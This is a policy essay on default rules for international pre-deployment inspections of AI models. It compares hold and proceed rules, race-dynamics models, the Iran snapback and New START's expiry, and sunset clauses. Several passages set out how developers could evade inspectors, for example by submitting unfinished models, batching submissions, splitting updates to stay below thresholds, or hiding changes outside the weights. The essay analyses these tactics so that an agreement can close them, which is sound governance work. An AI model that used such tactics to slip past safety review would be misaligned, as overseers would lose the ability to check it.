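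A rule also has to settle who loses when evidence is missing. WTO panels put the burden of proof on the state that complains, but A would struggle to prove that inspectors in B's offices did nothing for ten days. Ayres and Gertner's reasoning suggests putting the burden on whoever holds the records. A would have to show when it gave usable access, and B would have to show what its inspectors did each day. Any day that a side could not account for would count against it. This would catch an idle team that kept no records, but it would do much less against a team that ran pointless tests for ten days and logged every one.

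## How does each default change the incentive to race?

A week lost in an inspection matters to A and B mainly because each wants to deploy first. Each will therefore judge a default rule partly by how much of its lead it could lose while waiting, and their developers will look for ways to reduce that loss.

### A 12-week lead under each rule

Suppose A's company finishes its model in week 0 and a company in B finishes a comparable one in week 12. Each state inspects the other's model.

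| Rule | A deploys | B deploys | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | Week 0 | Week 12 | 12 weeks |
| Hold; both inspections take 5 weeks | Week 5 | Week 17 | 12 weeks |
| Hold; B's inspectors take 15 weeks and A's take 5 | Week 15 | Week 17 | 2 weeks |
| Proceed after 5 weeks; B's inspectors need 15 and A's need 5 | Week 5 | Week 17 | 12 weeks |

If both models are held for five weeks, both companies lose five weeks of sales, but A's lead stays at 12 weeks. A's lead is 12 weeks plus B's wait minus A's wait, and a hold rule sets no limit on how far it can fall. If B's inspectors took 20 weeks and A's took five, B's company would deploy three weeks before A's. Under the proceed rule, neither company waits more than five weeks unless the other state objects. Without an objection, A therefore keeps a lead of at least seven weeks, even if its own inspectors clear B's model at once.

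The waits can differ even if neither state is stalling. A's model may be the first of its kind, so B's inspectors have to invent tests for it. By week 12, A's inspectors may be able to reuse those tests on B's model. A hold rule would then impose the longer delay on whichever state was ahead, and would do so with each new model.

A long wait can also put A behind developers in countries outside the agreement. If one of them finishes a similar model in week 9 and deploys it at once, A is four weeks ahead after a 5-week wait and six weeks behind after a 15-week wait.

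### What a shorter lead does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who succeeds, while for a team with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

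If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader settles on

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

where Δ is its lead over the second team and *s* cannot exceed 1. If the leader were any more careful, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking.

As an invented example, suppose enmity is 1 and A's 12-week lead corresponds to a Δ of 0.6. A then chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If an unequal hold cuts the lead to two weeks, Δ falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. In this model, a smaller lead always makes the leader less careful, unless the remaining lead is still large enough for it to choose full safety.

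The model fits the inspection case only loosely. A's company has already finished its AI model by week 0, so it can no longer skimp on that one, though it could skimp on the next if it expected to lose ten weeks again. The model also has no inspectors, and a good inspector would catch some of the skimping.

There is some experimental evidence that position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Behaviour in a laboratory game is weak evidence of how governments would act. But if the result carries over, B is more likely than A to cut corners from the start, and a long hold that put A behind would tempt A to do the same.

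Narrowing the gap could therefore help or hurt. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a powerful version that it understands poorly, or deploy a weaker, safer one. A disaster harms both states. If the states are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, the one behind will gamble on a risky version, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, it deploys the risky version only if it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous. Whether B's slow inspection of A makes the world safer would depend on how hostile the two states are, which an agreement can't determine.

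Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements can lead states to take more risk. When neither state is deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer may lead one state to deploy them, which can cancel or outweigh the improvement. Inspections could have this effect. Suppose that without inspections, a developer would release a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it knows that inspectors catch half of all dangerous models, it may instead submit a riskier one with a 3% chance, and the chance that a dangerous model gets through rises to 1.5%.

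### Does the wait reward careful work?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, precautions always slow a developer down. A hold rule could change that, because a developer that prepares better evidence of safety may get through the inspection faster.

Suppose A's company could spend three more weeks on safety before submitting its model, and that this would cut B's inspection from 15 weeks to 10. Under a hold rule, the extra work would let the company deploy in week 13 instead of week 15. Under a proceed rule with a 5-week limit, it would delay deployment from week 5 to week 8. This difference is probably the best argument for a hold, but it depends on B's inspectors finishing sooner when the evidence is better. If they take 15 weeks regardless, a hold gives A's company no reason to spend the three weeks.

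A proceed rule can reward care if a timely objection blocks the release and inspectors can learn enough in five weeks to object to the right models. Suppose an objection would delay A's company by 15 weeks and has a 30% chance of happening. The expected delay is 4.5 weeks, so it would be worth spending three weeks on work that removed the risk of an objection. If nothing happens when B objects, critics are right that a proceed rule turns inspection into a formality.

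Neither default does much to slow AI development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power each may use for research would stretch this to 69 months. Each laboratory improves its chance of winning by going faster but bears only part of the danger it adds. If one slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

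In this model, requiring more safety work reduces risk much less than slowing down does. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under the common rule. These figures are illustrative, but the reasoning does not depend on their exact values. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but lets the companies develop as fast as they like.

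The same reasoning applies to both defaults. If every model waits five weeks, a developer that finishes a week earlier still deploys a week earlier, so being first is worth as much as before.

### What inspectors learn about the race

Inspectors who examine a model for safety also learn how capable it is. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not enough to threaten its security. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

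For AI, the default affects how much the inspectors see. Under a hold rule, B's team can keep asking questions until it is satisfied, and in 15 weeks it may learn a good deal about how A's company trained the model. Under a proceed rule, the team has five weeks before the company can deploy without its consent. But deployment lets B's developers copy the model's abilities through distillation, which they can't do during a hold.

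Knowing more about a rival may make the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead is less willing to take risks for a small advantage. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

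Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that states compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but drastically reduce safety to win when they discover they are close. A and B could limit this problem by having inspectors report only whether a model passed, but B's government would find it hard to ignore what its own inspectors had seen.

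### Early submission, split releases and new labels

Developers would adapt to either default, though most of the responses described here are inferences from their incentives.

Under a proceed rule, the simplest trick is to submit the model before it is finished. If A's company hands over an early version in week −5, the 5-week clock runs out in week 0, and the company can deploy the finished model on the day it is ready. B's inspectors will have spent those five weeks on a model the company was still changing. Early submission is less useful under a hold rule, because the inspectors can refuse to finish until they have seen the final version, though it may still secure an earlier place in the queue.

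An agreement could start the five-week clock only when the developer freezes the model, and require the deployed weights to match the frozen ones. Then a developer that finds a flaw in week 4 has to choose between fixing it, which restarts the clock, and saying nothing. To avoid this, the agreement should allow repairs that the inspectors approve without restarting the clock. The inspectors could also practice on early versions without counting that time toward the five weeks.

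Under a proceed rule, a company could also submit several models at once. If it submits five on the same day and B has one team that needs five weeks for each, the team finishes one before the clock runs out and the other four go ahead uninspected. If only one of the five is dangerous and the team can't tell which, it has a one in five chance of inspecting that one. Under a hold rule, submitting five at once would only lengthen the company's own queue. A proceed rule therefore needs a limit on how many clocks one developer can have running.

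A developer can avoid any rule that applies only to large changes by splitting a release into smaller updates. Suppose an update needs a new inspection if it improves a model's test score by more than 10%. Four updates of 3% each would avoid inspection, though together they improve the score by 12.6%. Measuring each update against the last fully inspected model would trigger an inspection at the fourth update.

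When the United States restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, Nvidia designed a chip for that market, the H20, that stayed within the limits. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes a bill that would close this loophole by automatically refusing export licences for new chips that come close to the thresholds. A similar clause for AI models would catch those that score just below the threshold. But developers could then design models to stay under the new, lower threshold, so inspectors would still need the power to examine models below it.

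Finally, a company may deploy just before the rule takes effect. If its model is due two weeks after the start date and it expects a 15-week hold, it can avoid the hold by releasing an unfinished version three weeks early. Under the proceed rule, it could save at most five weeks this way. A and B could apply the rule to everything released after the day they sign, but developers would then have a reason to hurry during the talks.

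In each of these cases except submitting early and submitting several models at once, the developer has more to gain under a hold rule because it avoids a longer wait.

### The race moves into internal use

During a hold on deployment, A's company can still use the model for its own research. If the model speeds up that research by half, the company makes 22.5 weeks of ordinary progress in a 15-week hold, a gain of 7.5 weeks.

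B's company gets no such help until its own model is ready in week 12. By then A's company has done 18 weeks' worth of ordinary work since finishing its model, and it keeps that lead because both companies work at the faster speed from week 12. The long hold cuts the gap between the two releases from 12 weeks to two, but it does not reduce A's lead in research, which a worried government in B would care about most.

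The hold does not cause the extra 7.5 weeks, because A's company would also use the model internally under a proceed rule. But the hold may add to them by freeing computing power that would have served customers. In Gan's model, a laboratory racing at full speed spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety and the rest on customers, and it has to quadruple its research computing to double its pace. Moving all the customers' share to research would therefore multiply its speed by √(0.95 ÷ 0.50), or about 1.38. This is an upper limit, because the company would still need some of that computing power to sell its older models.

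Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, made much the same prediction about a voluntary slowdown. He said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

A long gap between finishing a model and deploying it may also make restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Both risk disaster if either gets ahead of what safety research can handle. They race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between.

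Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay of *L*, when the rival deploys. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before the other responds. If *g* is 0.6, a 5-week delay allows a secret lead of two weeks of full-speed work, and a 15-week delay allows six. For a range of risks, the firms can restrain themselves only if the delay is short enough.

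A hold rule lengthens this delay for the successor that A's company is building, out of B's sight, with the model under inspection. It doesn't lengthen the delay for the inspected model itself, which B's team can see from the first day. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a capability earns nothing and endangers nobody before deployment. Internal use makes both assumptions doubtful, so the real temptation to cheat is probably stronger than in their model.

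They suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting progress before deployment. Another answer is to require a review before internal use. The system OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026 requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company runs these reviews itself, so they would reassure B only if B could check them.

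An agreement could place a short hold at the first of these gates and a longer one at the second, but the short hold would achieve little. If A's company had to wait two weeks before using the model internally, it would have 13 weeks of faster research instead of 15 and gain 6.5 weeks instead of 7.5. To remove the gain entirely, the first hold would have to last as long as the second, and B would need to be able to detect a breach inside A's data centres.

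Proposed American laws do not go that far. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two federal bills from the summer of 2026 that cover internal use. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on some internal models that had shown they could speed up AI research. A developer could meet these reporting duties without delaying anything, but they would at least create records that foreign inspectors might one day ask to see.

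### When would a state leave?

If A's model is held for 15 weeks and B's for 5, A's lead is 2 weeks inside the agreement and could be 12 weeks outside it. Under the proceed rule, A's lead is 12 weeks either way, so leaving would only bring its sales forward. This supports the claim that a hold rule punishes the leader and gives it a reason to leave, but only when the holds are unequal. Equal holds don't shorten A's lead, so A would have no lost lead to recover by leaving.

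A also has to consider what B does next. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns illustrative payoffs to an agreement under which two countries pause development. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly while the other waits gets 3.2 if it escapes timely detection, and if it is caught, both race. Leaving openly is a mistake on these numbers, because the other country will race too. Cheating pays unless the chance *d* of being caught in time is high enough:

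3.2(1 − *d*) + 1.0*d* ≤ 2.5, so *d* ≥ 32%

A hold on deployment easily passes this test because B would notice a public release within a day, but a hold on internal use might not pass.

In Gan's example, the danger of cheating also grows with time. Computing power keeps increasing during the pause, so a country that secretly breaks the pause needs less time to catch up: 12 months at the start, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. At the assumed cost of monitoring, both countries are willing to stay in the pause until about month 19, or about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Deployment holds of a few weeks are much shorter, but a ban on using new models in research would face the same problem if it lasted for years.

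Access to the other country's market could be another reason to stay. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes testing both countries' models before deployment for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control, using standards from a neutral technical body. A country that left such a scheme might lose its foreign customers. That risk would probably deter China more than the United States. MacCarthy reports that Chinese models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects companies to many models, while American developers officially don't serve users in China.

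### The 2026 debate on pacing

People were already calling publicly for a pause or slowdown in AI development in 2023, and in 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies backed a slowdown. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI's models showed what a more capable group might do. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

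His plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman supported the proposal and said OpenAI would admit such evaluators too.

Amodei wants to pace AI development, not halt it. He defines pacing to mean that companies take enough time to make a model safe and outsiders confirm this, which is close to a hold on each model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thinks a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restrictions on chip exports. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added a proposal for legal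 speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. These limits would cover internal use, which a deployment rule does not.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. The objection is fair and also applies to states. The leader in a race gains if everyone slows down by the same amount and keeps their places.

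The Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* made this point about the United States. It called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown at the time, saying that "whoever wins AI wins."

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably of China's AI development, to get a mutual deal. In an earlier essay, they explained that second place is so frightening because, if AI gives one country unassailable military power, the other could face annihilation in a war.

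This objection applies to equal holds, because they would keep B 12 weeks behind in the market each time. But it is stronger against a pause in development than against a hold on deployment. B cannot catch up during a pause. During a deployment hold, its laboratories can work as fast as they like, and if they finish their next model first, it will also be first in the queue.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, offer a gentler way to win over the country that is behind. That country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This deal can hold without outside enforcement, but when being first is very valuable, it works only if the gap between the two countries is of certain sizes. Amodei and many American officials would also hesitate to share technology with China while restricting its access to chips.

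Supporters of a hold rule say that it makes restraint safe by slowing both sides, and they are partly right. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop, and if they cannot observe each other well, each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first. A visible hold on both A and B would remove each side's doubt about whether the other has stopped deployment, but not about whether it has stopped research, where the doubt matters more.

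Gan's calculations suggest that a leader can afford more restraint than its lead implies. A country that is behind makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and that source dries up as the gap closes. If *u* is the ratio of this borrowed progress to the country's own, then

time to catch up ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

With a *u* of 3.9, which fits Gan's example but is not a measurement, the result is 2. B would then need about 24 weeks to catch A, even if A's company stopped all development in week 0. If B relied entirely on its own research, it would need only 12 weeks. But if borrowing matters anywhere near as much as a *u* of 3.9 implies, A would keep its technical lead after losing ten weeks in the market.

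A and B are likely to want different defaults while A is ahead. B can close the gap in the market only if A's models wait longer than B's, which a hold rule allows and a short proceed rule largely prevents. If both governments thought B might be ahead in two years, they would have more reason to agree on a rule they could accept whether they were ahead or behind.

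## Should holds, clearances and the rule itself expire?

A default rule that A and B can both accept now may suit only one of them in two years if the lead has changed hands or inspectors have better tests. A sunset clause deals with this by ending something on a set date unless somebody renews it. An inspection agreement could set an end date for a hold on one model, a clearance already given, or the default rule itself.

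| What expires | Whom the date protects | As the date approaches |
|---|---|---|
| A hold on one model | A's company, against an endless inspection | A can wait it out; B must finish or find a reason to renew |
| A clearance | B, and the people the model could harm | A must resubmit in time; B gets another chance to stall |
| The default rule or the whole agreement | Whichever state comes to regret it | The state that would do better without it has little reason to negotiate |

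### Ten years and a reversed veto

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which included a 24-day access procedure, also set end dates for many of its restrictions. UN limits on Iran's missile programme ended in October 2023, and a ban on enriching uranium at the Fordow plant was to last 15 years. The UN Security Council had endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which was due to end on 18 October 2025.

These dates weakened the deal long before they arrived. President Trump cited the sunset provisions as one reason for withdrawing the United States in May 2018, although Iran was complying at the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

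Until October 2025, a participant in the Iran nuclear deal could bring back the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. The Security Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Under Resolution 2231, however, once a participant reported what it believed to be "significant non-performance", six earlier resolutions would come back into force unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia and China could not prevent this with a veto, because a veto could only block the resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted.

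The accuser could call off this "snapback" by telling the Council within the 30 days that Iran had solved the problem. Otherwise all six resolutions would return, however small the breach. Iran had said that it would then have grounds to stop complying with the deal.

### The snapback of September 2025

Britain, France and Germany had to act by about mid-September 2025, because the 30-day process had to finish before the resolution expired. *E3 Prepared to Trigger Snapback by End of August* (Toumadje, 2025) quotes their warning of 8 August that they would start the process unless, by the end of the month, Iran reached a diplomatic solution or accepted an extension. To get the extension, Iran would have had to readmit inspectors, account for its highly enriched uranium and resume talks with the United States.

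Russia and China proposed a six-month extension without these conditions. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), Russia's first draft would also have stopped the Council from considering the deal during those months, so nobody could have triggered the snapback. Russia and China dropped that clause after other members objected.

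Iran did not accept the European offer, and the three governments gave notice on 28 August. They said Iran had over 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. On 19 September, four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. Nine votes would have been just enough to impose sanctions in the usual way, but Russia and China would surely have vetoed them. The outcome therefore depended on the Council voting on whether to keep sanctions lifted rather than whether to impose them. The six-month extension failed a week later by the same margin, and by the European account the sanctions returned on 28 September.

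Iran had been breaking the deal's limits since 2019. The Israeli and American bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025 made the matter more urgent, but the three governments offered to postpone, which suggests that the expiry date largely determined when they acted. If B could reopen a clearance only until day 90, it would have a similar reason to object on day 89, even if another month of testing would settle its doubts.

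### A trigger that two powers do not recognise

Russia and China maintain that the sanctions never came back. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia argued that the three European governments had lost the right to use the snapback by keeping their own sanctions on Iran, and had not gone through the deal's dispute-settlement procedure (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). If the notice was void, Resolution 2231 would have ended on schedule. China, Iran and Russia declared in *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) that it had ended that day.

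Britain replied that the process required only a participant's notification, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution's wording favours Britain, because it only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedure and cancels the October end date if the sanctions have already returned. But the Council has no judge to settle the matter. In 2020, Britain, France and Germany had themselves rejected an American attempt to trigger the snapback because the United States had left the deal. Both attempts to use an automatic rule ended in an argument about who was entitled to trigger it.

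That argument has since disabled much of the monitoring. The UN's sanctions committee for Iran has no fixed term, but the mandate of the experts who were to investigate violations expired on 26 September 2026, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* (2026). Russia and China had vetoed its renewal nine days earlier. In any case, the Council had never approved any experts, and the committee had no chair and could do no work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

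The sanctions therefore have no end date, but the panel meant to monitor them needed a new vote to continue after a year. An AI agreement with the same flaw could leave a hold in force after the inspectors who might lift it had lost their mandate. A clause that reinstates a hold should also reinstate the inspectors and their budget.

### New START expired after its inspections had stopped

The pandemic halted inspections under New START in March 2020. The United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, the one extension it allowed, but this did not restart inspections.

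After Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, the United States withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. In three consecutive reports, the US government could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. American officials later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But they had "high confidence" that there was no large breach, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

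Little verification remained when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The expiry ended the legal limit on warheads and each side's promise not to interfere with the other's monitoring by satellite and other means. Either government could then openly add warheads that would previously have violated the treaty.

Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, and on the day the treaty expired he said he wanted a new and better one. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister promised to stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen. They agreed to hold dialogues on nuclear risks but announced no new limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap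 Up Historic Summit*).

The date may also have encouraged those who wanted more weapons. An analyst writing as russianforces, in *Life after New START*, thought that American opponents of Russia's offer feared a build-up would be harder to justify later if they let 5 February pass. This is one observer's reading of their motives, but it is plausible, because an expiry date lets a government do openly what it would otherwise have to defend as a breach.

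A limit on missiles could survive almost six years without inspections because satellites can count silos and submarines. B can't use satellites to measure what a model is able to do. If B's inspectors lost access altogether, a hold rule would block every new model from A, and A would probably leave the agreement. A proceed rule would let every model through unchecked until the agreement ended. A and B would therefore do better to tie one deadline to the inspections, so that they have to renegotiate if, for example, no inspector has had usable access for 60 days.

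### Do legislators review laws or just renew them?

American legislators have used sunset clauses for decades, and they usually renew what would otherwise expire. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, under which state agencies would close unless the legislature voted to keep them. About 35 other states adopted similar laws within a few years. Roughly a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because reviewing agencies took a lot of time and few important ones closed.

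Texas kept its law, and in 2017 the lieutenant governor held up a bill that would have preserved several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, to get votes on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save the board. B could likewise hold up the renewal of an inspection agreement to get concessions on unrelated issues.

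Expiry dates in surveillance law have led to both routine renewal and real review. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government 16 surveillance powers that were to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, then repeatedly renewed, with little change, the power that the government was using to collect Americans' phone records. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much the government was collecting, and because of this new information, Congress used the next expiry date, in June 2015, to end the bulk collection.

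The law behind the FDA's review deadlines also expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time since 1992. Congress shortened the review target for standard drugs at the first renewal, when the agency had five years of results under the old target. These few cases can't show how often a sunset clause leads to a serious review, but they suggest that A and B should choose an expiry date by which they will have evidence to discuss.

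### A 90-day clearance and a 35-day inspection

Suppose B clears models for 90 days at a time, and that each renewal needs another full inspection of 35 days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A's company submits the model |
| 35 | B clears it, and sales begin |
| 90 | Last day to resubmit without a gap in sales |
| 125 | The first clearance lapses as the second inspection ends |

The company has to resubmit after 55 days of sales. From then on, B's inspectors spend 35 of every 90 days on a model they have already passed. If the company waited for each clearance to lapse before resubmitting, customers would lose the model for 35 of every 125 days.

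The inspection workload grows quickly with the number of models. With a new model every 21 days, B needs two teams if each model needs only one inspection. If each model stays on sale for 360 days, it needs four inspections, which take one team 140 days, so B would need seven teams. A one-week check at each renewal would reduce that to three, though a week might be too short to find anything new. Developers could also withdraw older models instead of renewing them, which would save inspectors' time but force customers to switch.

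An overrun does more damage at a renewal than at a launch. If the second inspection takes 50 days, the model is off the market from day 125 to day 140, and a hospital or bank that relies on it has to manage without it.

Under American administrative law, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence remains valid until the agency decides. The licence of one reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, was due to expire in September 2013, and the reactor ran for five more years before regulators granted the renewal. A similar rule would protect A's customers from a slow inspector, but it would also give A a reason to obstruct the renewal, since the model would stay on sale in the meantime. The old clearance should therefore continue only while the delay is B's fault.

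### When the model changes first

A clearance could also lapse whenever the developer retrains the model, because retraining can immediately invalidate the test results. A time limit instead addresses risks that emerge gradually in an unchanged model, as users learn new ways around its safeguards or inspectors discover that their old tests missed something.

Inspectors can detect retraining if they can compare the deployed weights with the ones they tested. The comparison would not reveal a change outside the weights, such as connecting the model to a tool that lets it send money or run laboratory equipment. The agreement would have to list such changes and require the developer to report them.

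Repairs are a harder problem, because a company that finds a fault on day 60 might leave it alone if retraining could take the model off the market for 35 days. A clock that restarts after every change creates the same incentive. The agreement could let a repaired model run under the old clearance for two weeks while inspectors compare the two versions, provided the company reports the fault immediately.

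Neither kind of expiry helps when somebody finds a danger in an unchanged model that B has just cleared. The jailbreak that led to the order against Anthropic became known within three days of Fable 5's launch. To withdraw a clearance in such a case, B would need something like a snapback, but the Iranian version would work badly between two states. If a clearance ended 30 days after B's complaint unless both sides voted to keep it, B could remove any model from the market by withholding its vote. Thirty days would also be far too long if someone was using the model to make a pathogen.

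A narrower power would let B suspend a cleared model at once if B reported one of a few dangers agreed in advance. The suspension would end after ten days unless a neutral expert had reviewed B's evidence and confirmed the finding. Resolution 2231 spared contracts signed before the snapback, provided they complied with the deal. A and B could similarly give existing customers time to switch when a clearance expires only because of its age, but they could not reasonably do so when a danger has been confirmed.

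### Renewing a hold, and renewing the rule

If a hold ends unless B renews it with reasons, the state that wants to keep waiting has to do the work. The difficulty is deciding who may renew it. If B can renew alone as often as it likes, the end date adds only paperwork, but if A must agree, A will always refuse. One compromise would make each renewal harder to get than the last. After 30 days, B's inspectors could extend the hold by 14 days by giving written reasons. They would then need to persuade a neutral expert to allow a final 14 days. The hold could last at most 58 days, just under the 60-day maximum considered as a remedy for stalling.

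The default rule itself needs a review because its first version would rest on immature tests and on guesses about how long inspections take. If the review came after 20 completed inspections, for example, A and B would have a record of how often inspectors overran, who caused the delays and what inspectors found in the extra time. Either state could ask for an earlier review if a dependable way to check models inside sealed hardware appeared sooner. Better methods might justify a shorter clock, or a hold on models that inspectors previously had no useful way to test.

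If the rule lapsed before A and B agreed on a new one, each country's own law would apply again. In 2026, that would leave American developers largely free to deploy, so the United States could get its preferred default by refusing every compromise. If the old rule instead stayed in force until both states agreed to replace it, whichever state it favoured could refuse to change it. Extending the old rule for a limited period, such as six months, would at least give both states time to negotiate after the deadline without making it permanent.

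A fixed end date also creates a loophole for models submitted shortly before it. Suppose a hold rule ends on day 365 and A's company submits a model on day 345. Even if the inspectors find a danger, the company can wait 20 days and deploy legally. The old rule should therefore continue to cover every model submitted while it was in force, even if the company withdraws the model and resubmits it on day 366.
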